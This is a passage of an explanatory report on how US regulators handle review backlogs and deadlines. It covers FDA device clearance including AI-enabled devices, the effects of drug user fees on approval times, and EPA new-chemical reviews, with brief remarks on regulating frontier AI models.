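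Defenders of the route emphasize that difference in risk. The 1976 law sorted devices into three classes so that companies and officials could put more effort into the most dangerous ones. If a cleared thermometer reads half a degree high, the manufacturer can replace it or issue a correction, and few patients will come to harm. Delaying every thermometer for a clinical trial would make little sense when correcting one later is so easy.

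This defence is persuasive for most cleared devices, but not for implants, because correcting a faulty one requires another operation. The defence also depends on someone noticing the fault. By the definition of rubber-stamping used here, 510(k) is a real review of whether a device resembles an older one and meets the controls for its category, but it comes close to a rubber stamp when the serious risk lies in something the comparison leaves out.

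### AI-enabled medical devices

Equivalence is harder to judge for software that reads medical scans. Of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices that Kim counts, 1,195, or about 96%, were cleared through 510(k). The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024. According to Emergo by UL, the agency has now authorised more than 1,300.

The 96% figure is slightly below the 510(k) share for all the devices in the table above. Kim argues that AI devices get unusually light treatment because only 16 of them are in class III, while by his count class III makes up about 22% of all authorised devices that need review. That 22% seems too high given that the FDA granted 41 new premarket approvals in 2025, and it may include changes to devices that already had approval. Judging by the available numbers, the FDA seems to treat AI devices much like other devices.

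Kim mainly objects that the FDA assigns risk by a device's purpose and largely ignores how the device works. An AI system that traces the boundaries of organs can fall into the same category as software that adjusts an image's brightness. The five largest categories of AI device contain nearly half of the total and have no special controls that address AI. Class II includes both an app that analyses snoring and a program that helps doctors assess a stroke within six hours, although a mistake about a stroke could do far more harm.

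An AI device's clearance can also go back to products that contain no AI. WRDensity, which the FDA cleared in 2020, uses AI to assess breast density in scans. Its chain of predicates runs back through conventional devices to at least 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end. Two programs with the same purpose can fail on different patients, so the older program's good record may be weak evidence of how well the newer one works.

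Even a close match in design is weak evidence that two machine-learning models perform alike. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the language model BERT several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer. The resulting models' accuracy differed by tens of percentage points. A reviewer who compared only their designs would have found them identical, so comparing trained models means little without test results.

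The tests also have to use the right data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng, whose 2022 review Kim cites, compared the original accuracy of 86 deep-learning systems for reading scans with their accuracy on data from elsewhere. Seventy did worse on the outside data. The drop was five points or less for about half of the systems, but a few lost more than 20. The review was not designed to measure FDA-cleared products, so these rates may not apply to them. Still, they show why a hospital can't rely on a developer's own validation, particularly if the hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the developer's data.

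Joshi and colleagues, whom Kim also cites, found in 2024 that manufacturers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of authorised AI devices. The other 97% may still have been tested, since a company might have used stored scans with known diagnoses, or run a trial without disclosing it. Stored scans may be enough to test software that measures an organ on an image, but they can't show whether patients do better when software changes how doctors treat them.

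A low number of recalls could mean that devices work well or that nobody is checking them, so recalls may be a poor guide to the faults that remain. When a pump breaks, it stops, and the nurse reports it. But if software misses tumours slightly more often at one hospital than at another, each error may look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Staff would notice the pattern only if they collected the correct diagnoses and compared results across many patients.

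The FDA has responded by relying more on monitoring after sale, partly because developers update software too often for a full review each time. Kim doubts this will work, given the agency's record of following up on problems. He suggests treating medical AI more like a drug or creating a separate FDA centre for it. Either would require more evidence and more reviewers able to judge it. The draft fee agreement is more modest. According to Innolitics, it is the first to name generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own) as areas where the FDA will build expertise.

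A regulator of frontier models would have good reason to copy 510(k). Developers often release modest updates, and if most releases were minor, a reviewer could save a lot of work by running the same safety tests on the old and new versions and concentrating on the differences. But developers build frontier models to do things that earlier ones could not, and the tests for the old version may not cover those abilities. So the regulator would have to measure each change rather than accept the developer's description of it.

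## User fees and the speed of drug review

The FDA began charging drug companies for reviews in 1992, ten years before it charged device makers. Approvals became much faster over the following decade. Researchers still disagree about how much of the speedup came from the additional reviewers and how much from the deadlines that came with the fees.

### Drug review before the fees

In the late 1980s the FDA took 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to ASPE. Antibiotics, heart drugs and AIDS treatments were among the drugs waiting for review. Companies had trouble finding out where their applications stood, and the agency lacked the staff to hold even required meetings. More than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, a history by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association.

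A 1962 law had already given the FDA 180 days to review each application, but Olson (2002) notes that the agency seldom, if ever, met that deadline. One reason may be that the law did nothing to encourage or force it to comply.

Drug companies had opposed fees. In 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, wrote to the heads of the congressional oversight committees that if Congress passed the fees, the agency would aim to review the most novel drugs in six months and the rest in 12. The prospect of faster reviews won the industry over, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act that year.

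### The terms of the bargain

A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and $3.24 million in fiscal 2023. Companies also pay annual fees for drugs they already sell. At 2023 rates, about eight years of annual fees on one drug would equal its application fee. These annual fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve more drugs, because the law sets a target for total fee revenue and the FDA adjusts its fees to meet it. An additional approval mostly divides the same total among more products.

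The FDA may spend the fees only on drug review, not on food or medical devices. At first it also couldn't use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, but Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002.

Another safeguard stops Congress from using the fees to replace public money. Each year the FDA must spend at least as much of its congressional funding on drug review as it did in a base year, adjusted for inflation. The base year was 1992 until the first renewal changed it to 1997. If the agency spends too little, it loses the right to collect and use the fees.

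In return for the fees, the FDA commits to performance goals and reports on them to Congress every year. The law expires every five years, and the fees stop unless Congress renews it. Olson argues that this gives the FDA's drug centre, which gets most of the fees, a strong reason to meet its goals.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) counted the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff working on drug review in 1992 and 2,346 in 2000. The count includes staff who review biologics, which are medicines derived from living sources such as animals or microorganisms.

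Fee income was less steady than the review workload. Between 1998 and 2002 the FDA collected about $57 million less than it had expected, because companies submitted fewer applications. Small firms' first applications and drugs for rare diseases could also be exempt from the fee. In 2001 the FDA waived the fee for 32% of applications, but reviewers still had to examine them. To keep its staff, the agency had to draw on fees saved from earlier years.

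### More reviewers or better incentives?

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They compared approval times with the number of FDA staff, adjusting for differences between companies. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from fees or taxes.

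Carpenter and colleagues found that the Act had no effect on approval times beyond that of the staff it helped to pay for. Outsourcing-Pharma reported this as bad news for the Act, under the misleading headline *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"*. Federal funding had already been increasing the number of reviewers quickly for about five years before 1992, and approvals had been getting faster. The fees helped that growth in staff continue. The researchers estimated that approval would still have taken around 24 months on average if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level.

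The figure of 3.3 months can't apply to every increase in staff. By Olson's count, the FDA's drug centre grew by 372 people between 1992 and 2000, which would imply that review times fell by about 12 months. GAO's broader count rose by 1,069, which would imply a fall of 35 months, more than the average review had taken. The estimated fall therefore depends on who counts as review staff. The gains must also shrink as the queue disappears, because extra reviewers can't shorten the wait below the time the review itself takes.

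Olson doubts that staff numbers explain the improvement. Olson analysed average review times for each year from 1971 to 1998 and found that reviews were 34% to 35% shorter after the Act, even after accounting for the FDA's resources and the number of applications. Before 1992, reviews had tended to take longer in years when the drug centre had more staff. Olson concludes that the Act changed the agency's incentives, because it could now lose money if it missed its goals.

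That analysis uses only 28 yearly averages, few of them from after the Act. The earlier link between more staff and longer reviews is also hard to interpret. Congress may have added reviewers because applications were becoming more complicated, in which case reviews might have taken even longer without the extra staff.

Berndt and colleagues used data on 662 approved drugs to estimate how approval times would have changed without the Act. They adjusted for the type of drug and whether the FDA had given it priority. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before 1992. They fell by more than 9% a year during the Act's first five years and by about 5% a year during the next five.

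Average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have fallen only to 20.4 months, so Berndt and colleagues attribute about 62% of the drop to the Act. Nearly all of the drop had come by 1997, when the average was 14.9 months. They suggest that the FDA made the easiest changes first.

Under the first Act, one approved drug in ten still waited 42 months or more, much longer than the average. Berndt and colleagues also found that the Act had no appreciable effect on how long companies spend testing drugs in people before they apply. That testing typically takes two to four times as long as the FDA's review.

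The 62% estimate by Berndt and colleagues doesn't contradict the one by Carpenter and colleagues, because it includes the effects of additional staff, deadlines, and anything else that changed at the FDA after 1992. Berndt and colleagues also assumed that approval times would have kept falling at the old rate without the Act. They might have fallen faster if Congress had kept adding reviewers at the pace of the late 1980s.

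Nobody can tell from the FDA's history alone whether the money or the new deadlines sped up drug review, because the agency got both together. The 180-day limit of 1962 suggests that a deadline achieves little with neither funding for the staff to meet it nor a penalty for the agency if it misses it. There is no equally clear example of funding without deadlines, so anyone designing a new regulator has reason to provide both.

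### What faster review cost the FDA

GAO also reported that median approval time fell between 1993 and 2001, from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. But for standard drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, the median rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001.

One reason was that more applications needed a second review. The FDA approved 54% of standard drugs and biologics on the first attempt in 1998, but 37% in 2001. If reviewers finished shortly before the deadline, they had little time to settle remaining questions with the company, so they sent a deficiency letter and the application went through another round of review.

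The Act also covered biologics, but their approvals did not get consistently faster. The median approval time was 15 months in 1993, 32 in 1995, 12 in 1997 and 22 in 2001. The FDA approved few biologics each year, so a few slow cases could change the median a lot. Some companies also had trouble making a product that matched the one they had tested in patients, a problem that more reviewers could not have fixed.

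The first renewal, in 1997, shortened the deadline for most standard drugs to ten months and added goals for giving companies advice. A typical meeting with a company during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers. Reviewers estimated that a comprehensive meeting took 125 to 545 hours of staff time, mostly in preparation. The higher figure is about a third of one reviewer's working year. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in fiscal 2001.

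The agency also struggled to keep its reviewers. GAO compared the average share of staff who left each year from 1998 to 2000 with the rates at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and across the federal government.

| Occupation | FDA | NIH | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statisticians | 14.1% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Medical officers | 10.5% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Pharmacologists | 9.6% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
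| Biologists | 9.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Microbiologists | 9.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Chemists | 5.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

At an attrition rate of 14.1% a year, more than half of a group of statisticians would leave within five years. FDA officials blamed the departures on the higher salaries that experienced reviewers could get from drug companies. The agency gave about 250 reviewers a retention allowance, which federal rules capped at 10% of basic pay.

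GAO suggests that the heavier workload may have contributed to these departures. But it compares the FDA's attrition rates with those of other agencies and does not give the FDA's rates from before the Act. Drug companies would have recruited the FDA's statisticians even without deadlines.

FDA officials said reviewers also gave up training to meet their goals. The agency recommended about 20 days a year of training, mentoring and professional development. Staff in the drug centre averaged 19 days in 2000 and 2001, but those in the biologics centre averaged only 12.

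The improvement also took resources from other parts of the FDA. The agency had about 9,000 staff in both 1992 and 2000, but as drug review grew, full-time posts for other work fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The FDA reported fewer inspections of medical device factories.

The rule protecting public funding partly caused this shift. The FDA could not tell exactly how much it had spent on drug review until the end of the year, and it would have lost the fees if it had spent too little. It therefore spent more than the minimum every year, by as much as 23% in 1996. Congress later allowed it to fall up to 5% short without losing the fees. Between 1994 and 2001, the FDA also had to find about $250 million for staff pay rises that Congress had not funded, which would have left less money for its other work even without the Act.

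### Did faster approval let through more dangerous drugs?

Consumer groups worried that reviewers under pressure would approve unsafe drugs. GAO counted the newly approved drugs that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons. Six of the 193 drugs approved in the eight years before the Act came off the market (3.1%), compared with nine of the 259 approved in the eight years after (3.5%). At the earlier rate, about eight of the 259 would have been withdrawn, one fewer than the actual number.

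GAO found a much sharper rise when it divided the later period in two. The withdrawal rate was 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 (two withdrawals) and 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000 (seven withdrawals). The FDA objected that such small numbers could not support the comparison. GAO agreed that the small numbers made the rate unstable but stood by its analysis.

The FDA had the better argument. Five of the seven drugs were approved in a single year, 1997, and their approval times ranged from 6 months to almost 28. Withdrawals also depend on more than the original review. Doctors prescribed the allergy drug Seldane with medicines its label warned against. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite known deaths from liver failure until safer alternatives were available. Studies of drugs approved just before a deadline test the effect of haste more directly.

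Philipson and colleagues estimated in a 2008 study, which ASPE summarises, that faster access to drugs under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that came under the Act and were later withdrawn had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. On these figures the Act did far more good than harm, but the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market despite causing injuries or failing to work.

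### Who has influence over the FDA?

The fees have led critics to accuse the FDA of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The FDA could do this by favouring the companies that pay the most, or by making approval easier for the whole industry.

The evidence that user fees led to favouritism towards large companies is weak. Olson found that larger and more experienced companies got faster reviews for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, before the fees took effect, but not for those approved from 1993 to 1995. The 2003 study by Carpenter and colleagues also found no sign that large companies got faster approvals. In 2004, Carpenter, Feinstein and others reported an advantage for large firms, but their study period began in 1979, long before the fees.

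Companies have more obvious influence over the rules they all share. AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII* explains that before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals directly with the industry's trade associations. The agreement for 2023 to 2027 is 71 pages long. Congress still has to pass the law, but by then the FDA and the companies have settled most of the details.

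Patients and consumer groups get separate meetings. Minutes of a February negotiating session list only participants from the agency and the industry (FDA, 2026). In April, consumer groups got an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health and transparency (FDA, 2026). Their last meeting, on 20 May, was scheduled for half an hour to confirm that the negotiations had ended.

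Recent versions of the law call for monthly meetings with the public during negotiations. Researchers at Yale found that the FDA held only six in more than a year of talks on the current agreement (Hayes 2025, *Yale experts urge reforming*). The researchers propose letting public representatives join the main negotiations and having the FDA publish its replies to comments on the draft. They concede that this could slow the talks, but note that private talks have run late too.

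Some researchers think industry has influenced the standards for approval. Mitchell and colleagues, whose 2022 paper ASPE cites, argue that the user-fee system helped bring about changes that companies wanted, including more programmes for fast review and more meetings about trial design. Darrow and colleagues found in 2020 that the FDA had come to accept less data and to rely more on surrogate measures, such as a laboratory result in place of longer survival. They estimated that by 2018 fees were paying about 80% of drug reviewers' salaries.

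The fees didn't necessarily cause these changes. Patients had campaigned for faster approval before the Act, and Congress passed several other laws that encouraged it. The share of applications that eventually won approval rose from about 66% before the Act to roughly 80% for those submitted between 1993 and 1995. The FDA may have become more lenient, but it may also be that better advice improved the applications, or that companies were less willing to pay a fee to submit weak ones.

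Supporters of fees argue that companies should pay for a service that lets them start selling sooner. ASPE estimates that the fees make up only about 1% of the cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failures. Olson accepts that the system creates a potential conflict of interest, but argues that the same features made the FDA answerable for delay. Mark Fendrick, a researcher on the 2003 study, suggested that anyone worried about influence could pay for more reviewers in other ways.

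Fendrick's suggestion would not remove the industry's influence if companies still negotiated the goals. Congress could also keep the fees and give the companies less say over what the agency promises in return. Companies might then resist paying, since they accepted fees in 1992 for the prospect of faster review.

### The staff cuts of 2025

By fiscal 2024, fees provided almost half of the FDA's budget and 69% of its budget for conventional drugs. BIO says fees provide more than 75% of the money for drug review.

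In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off many staff across the health department. According to BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*, more than half of the FDA's senior leaders had left by then, some by choice. Those who left included the heads of the drug and biologics centres. Earlier research is little help in predicting the effect of such departures. Berndt and colleagues tested whether approvals slowed when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner, and got inconsistent results.

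Alexander Gaffney of AgencyIQ warned that the cuts could also make the FDA lose access to its fees. Fewer staff would mean less public money spent on drug review, and the FDA can use the fees only if that spending stays above a legal minimum. The rule was meant to stop Congress from withdrawing its support, but here it could have turned a modest cut in public funding into the loss of most of the review budget. Gaffney added that the layoffs included people who tracked the spending. The FDA seems to have avoided the penalty, since the fee programme was still running in 2026.

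The cuts had not clearly delayed decisions by 30 September 2025, the latest date covered by the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for that fiscal year. The agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, some of which came due after the layoffs. It decided 38 of 40 priority applications for new drugs and biologics on time, and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

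For applications received in fiscal 2025, the FDA was meeting eight of the ten goals and missing the other two because of one late decision each. But it had decided only four of that year's 30 standard applications for new drugs and biologics, so most of the evidence was still to come.

An understaffed agency would probably protect its published review dates first and let other work slip, as reviewers did with training in 2000 and 2001. In fiscal 2025 the FDA was meeting only 24 of 31 goals for meetings and other procedures, but it had met 25 of 32 the year before, so the layoffs may not be the reason for the missed goals. By the end of September it had filled only 17 of the 44 new posts allocated to its drug and biologics centres for the year.

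### The renewal due in 2027

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The politics of renewal were unusual, because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had criticised the fees, and Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had said he favoured lowering them. The FDA and the industry negotiated from November 2025 to May 2026, and in August they published their proposal for fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

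*PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the goals for reviewing new drugs would stay the same. According to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (Akin Gump, 2026), the base amount that the FDA raises in fees would fall by $48.3 million, mainly because the negotiators expect administrative savings. That is about 3% of the $1.43 billion base for fiscal 2026. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) describes the deal as the first in thirty years to get "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring".

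The proposal would end a fee adjustment for hiring and retaining staff, and limit another that raises fees when the workload grows. It would also lower the maximum reserve the FDA can keep. In exchange, the agency would have to set aside enough money to restore staffing to its fiscal 2025 level, and could spend that money only on hiring and keeping drug-review staff. If applications rose faster than expected, the FDA would be less able to respond than it is now.

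Some changes are meant to reduce the number of applications that need a second review. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a company could meet the FDA three to six months before applying to discuss its factories. If an inspection then found problems, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to give the company time to fix them. This could spare some companies a rejection. The extension would also let the FDA count a decision as on time up to three months after the original deadline, so comparisons of its performance before and after 2027 would need to use total approval time.

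The fees would also serve the administration's industrial policy. Companies would pay half the usual application fee if they had run at least one early-stage trial in the United States, and only American companies could get the small-business waiver. Neither change has much to do with how long reviews take.

In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges Congress to renew the Prescription Drug User Fee Act well before it expires. The Chamber puts median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. The FDA must send Congress its final recommendations by 15 January 2027, which leaves lawmakers about eight months to renew the law.

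Even a late renewal could do harm. BIO recalls that in earlier rounds, layoff notices were prepared for thousands of drug reviewers because the deadline was approaching. Some reviewers might take other jobs before Congress voted, and the FDA would then have to replace them while applications kept arriving.

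## Deadlines and what happens when they pass

When the FDA misses its target date for a drug, the company keeps waiting. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet the date. Some other laws give the applicant a right once the deadline passes. The default outcome for applications not decided in time matters most when reviewers are scarce, because it then applies to many applications.

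### Five default outcomes

| Default outcome | Applicant's position after the deadline | Likely failure when staff are short |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | May sell | Unexamined products reach the market |
| Deemed refusal | May not sell, but can appeal or reapply | Products stay off the market for no stated reason |
| Continued waiting | May not sell and has no decision to appeal | Delay, which can become a de facto ban |
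| Referral to a court or higher body | May not sell until that body acts | A second queue, or a decision by people with less expertise |
| Provisional release with conditions | May sell within limits while review or testing continues | Temporary permission lasts for years without a full review |

Deemed approval puts the most pressure on a regulator. Its staff may hurry, or refuse applications they have barely read so that none are approved by default. They may also avoid the deadline, as California's insurance department does by asking insurers to waive it. A similar rule applied to medical devices until 1990, and OpenAI's proposal for AI would have much the same effect whenever CAISI ran out of staff.

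Under deemed refusal, an overloaded regulator can reject products by doing nothing, and the applicant never learns what was wrong. But the applicant at least gets a decision to challenge. In England, a builder can appeal to the national government if the local council hasn't decided a planning application in time, which combines deemed refusal with referral to a higher body.

Taking a missed deadline to court doesn't add reviewers, and lawsuits take up staff time. Michal Ilana Freedhoff, who led the chemical safety office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Biden, told the Senate that each new lawsuit diverts agency staff from reviews they are already struggling to finish (*Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, 2026).

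Provisional release suits products the regulator can later withdraw. A government could order a company to switch off an AI model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recover a model whose weights people had downloaded. Someone also has to finish the review after release, and many e-cigarettes stayed on sale for years without a completed review.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

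American law on new industrial chemicals is a useful test because Congress changed the default outcome and kept the deadline. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. Until 2016 the EPA could restrict the chemical during those 90 days, but if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. In June 2016 Congress required the EPA to decide how risky each new chemical is before anyone makes it, so if the agency is late, the company has to wait.

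To reach a decision, EPA scientists estimate how the chemical would spread in the environment, how toxic it would be to people and wildlife, and how much of it workers and the public would encounter. They often rely on computer models or data on similar chemicals, because the company may have few test results of its own.

Before 2016 the EPA made formal risk decisions on only about 20% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the rest from review and let them go to market. Freedhoff says that reviewers sometimes took a quick look and felt confident the chemical was safe, but at other times the 90 days ran out before they knew enough. She doesn't say how many chemicals went to market because time ran out, and without that number nobody can judge how much harm the old default did.

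AFPM, a trade association for fuel and petrochemical manufacturers, says the EPA completed 65% of its reviews on time in 2016 and 95% within 180 days. For reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the agency typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. The on-time rate did fall, but the two figures measure different work, because under the old law reviewers could finish on time by dropping a chemical after a brief look.

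The EPA's yearly figures for full notices, which exclude exemption requests, show how the backlog developed. Completed reviews include notices that companies withdrew.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 |
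| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 |

In 2019 and 2020 the EPA completed far more reviews than it received notices, and it allowed 62% of the chemicals without restrictions. In 2022 and 2023 it fell behind and allowed only 18% without restrictions. Reviewers may have looked less closely in the faster years. But the administration changed in January 2021, and the EPA then became more willing to impose restrictions, so the figures don't show whether the faster reviews were less careful.

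The EPA rarely blocks a chemical outright. In 44% of the 2,267 reviews it completed between June 2016 and April 2025, it permitted the chemical with restrictions, sometimes while the company did further tests. In 34%, it permitted the chemical without restrictions, and in another 21%, the company withdrew its submission. The agency issued orders blocking 23 chemicals, and a federal appeals court later cancelled nine of those orders.

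AFPM complains that the EPA now finds an "unreasonable risk" in about 85% of chemicals, up from about 20% before 2016. The EPA did restrict or block about four in five of the chemicals it decided on in 2023 and 2024. But the agency can restrict a chemical for lack of information, without finding it dangerous. The earlier 20% is also close to the share of chemicals that then got any formal decision.

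### The changed default and the added work

The EPA says the 2016 law increased its workload about fivefold, because it went from deciding on 20% of submissions to deciding on all of them. That probably overstates the increase, because companies sent in 450 full notices in 2017 but only 192 in 2024. If notices had arrived at the 2017 rate under the old law, about 90 a year would have needed a formal decision, so the 2024 number is roughly double that. Reviewers had also spent some time on the chemicals they dropped without a formal decision. But each decision may now take longer, because the EPA looks at a chemical's foreseeable uses as well as those the company plans.

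Congress does not seem to have expected much extra work. Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the law as a Senate aide, recalls the EPA advising that the changes would simply write its existing practice into law. Some EPA staff later said they were shocked when they read the final text.

The backlog comes mainly from the added work and the lack of staff to do it. If Congress had required a full assessment of every chemical but kept the old default, the EPA would still have run short of reviewers, and companies would have sold chemicals it hadn't finished reviewing. If Congress had changed only the default, reviewers could still have cleared low-concern chemicals after a quick look, leaving mostly difficult ones in the queue. Under the new default, the backlog delays companies instead of exposing workers and the public to unreviewed chemicals.

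The default may also affect which submissions reviewers handle first. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can ask the EPA for an exemption from the full process, and the agency has 30 days to review the request. Until new rules came out in December 2024, the company could start production if the EPA hadn't acted within those 30 days. Between 2021 and 2023 the EPA received 758 exemption requests of all kinds, most of them for small quantities, and completed 751. Over the same years it received 666 full notices and completed only 476.

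Exemption requests also involve narrower questions, so they should be quicker to review. But deemed approval gave the EPA a strong reason to review them before full notices, since nothing could reach the market while a full notice waited. The EPA may also have gained some of the speed by refusing more requests. It denied 119 in 2022, up from two in 2020, although a stricter policy could also explain the increase.

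### Too few staff or poor management

Freedhoff told Congress early in the Biden administration that the new chemicals programme had only about half the resources it needed, and says this remains largely true. By March 2026 the part of the EPA that administers TSCA had about 320 people, down from roughly 360 when Biden left office. The agency had asked for 451.8 full-time-equivalent staff and $131.9 million to carry out the law in fiscal 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. Half of the 16 division directors in the wider chemical safety office had left within a year.

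Company fees pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*, 2026), so Congress has to fund most of the rest. AFPM says revenue from TSCA fees has grown 14-fold since 2016. Even so, chemical companies pay a far smaller share of the cost of review than drug companies do.

GAO puts more weight on management. It found that the new chemicals division did not follow seven of 13 recommended practices, and that its draft strategic plan did not consistently identify the resources each goal would need. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) describes this as siding with chemical manufacturers. The EPA accepted GAO's recommendations but warned that progress might be limited without much more money. Its inspector general also found too few staff to meet the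 deadlines, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

As evidence of improvement, the EPA told GAO that it had completed 32 risk assessments in November 2024 and 56 in December. But its monthly figures show that 35 of the December assessments were reworks, meaning revisions of earlier assessments in response to new information or questions. The number of first assessments fell from 27 to 21. Reworks made up almost a third of all assessments in the six months to March 2025. More complete notices would free some of the time spent on reworks, and 12 of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed wanted clearer instructions on what to submit or how the review works.

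Sixteen of the 19 said they had experienced delays. Six said slow reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. This could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a customer who can't buy the new chemical may keep using one that nobody has checked. According to Freedhoff, most chemicals on the EPA's list of those already in use were there when the 1976 law took effect and never had a safety review before sale.

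Other critics think the programme's reviews are too lenient, which could be true even if they are also slow. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the advocacy group PEER accuses EPA managers of altering risk assessments to get chemicals on the market. PEER also says that only 36 scientists handle all the requests.

### Chemical reviews in 2026

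The backlog has barely changed since April 2025, when the EPA had 564 cases under review. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports 584 in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 new chemicals under review in late May, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council, which represents manufacturers, doesn't say how many were waiting for the company to act. In April 2025, about a third of full notices were waiting for the company, including 81 that needed only its signature on an order.

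In February a Senate committee released a draft bill that would sort new chemicals into tiers for review. The draft left the deadlines blank, and Freedhoff said it was unclear whether a company could proceed if the EPA missed one. If companies could, Freedhoff warned, Congress would be returning to the less protective system it abandoned in 2016. The draft would also have required the agency to set up many new programmes and rules, mostly within a year. Freedhoff expected this work to pull senior scientists away from reviews. At a hearing in March, Republicans called the existing law burdensome, and Democrats said the lack of staff would hinder any overhaul (Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026)).

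Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached. The EPA's power to charge TSCA fees was due to expire on 30 September, and a temporary spending law extended it only to 11 December (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). After the elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew this power but probably wouldn't make larger changes.

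In August two environmental groups sued over EPA orders that conditionally allow companies to make two new chemicals for semiconductor manufacturing. Earthjustice, which announced the suit, says the agency approved immediate use despite possible risks, including cancer, that it admitted it lacked the information to calculate. The companies must stop production after a set time unless they or an industry consortium submit certain test results (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). This default favours caution, but people can still be exposed before the results arrive, and someone at the EPA then has to read them.

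### Do deadlines lower the quality of decisions?

The EPA misses its deadline so often that the date can't put much pressure on any one review. The FDA usually meets its drug deadlines, so its decisions are a better place to look for signs of haste. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine, they checked whether approval times changed after Congress introduced user fees and deadlines, using all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

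Once the deadlines were in place, approvals bunched up just before them. The researchers then compared the safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times. According to the original results, as reported by the medical marketing magazine MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in those two months since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the 216 others. The drugs approved near the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

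The deadline may not be to blame for the worse record of drugs approved near it, because risky drugs may take longer to review than easy ones. But the hardest cases should then run past the deadline, and drugs approved after it were in the comparison group, which had the better record. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison group also included all the early approvals.

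FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The researchers corrected their dataset and stood by their conclusion. Errors in the dates could matter a lot because the original result depends on about 20 drugs with serious problems, 14 of them approved just before a deadline. If four of those 14 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 5%, which is still a noticeable difference but a much weaker one.

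Carpenter and three other colleagues later reported, in a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, that approvals just before a deadline were also followed by more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggested that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review. Cohen and colleagues found a surge of approvals in December, also with excess safety problems, and this evidence doesn't depend on the disputed review deadlines. None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence as a whole suggests that last-minute approvals are riskier.

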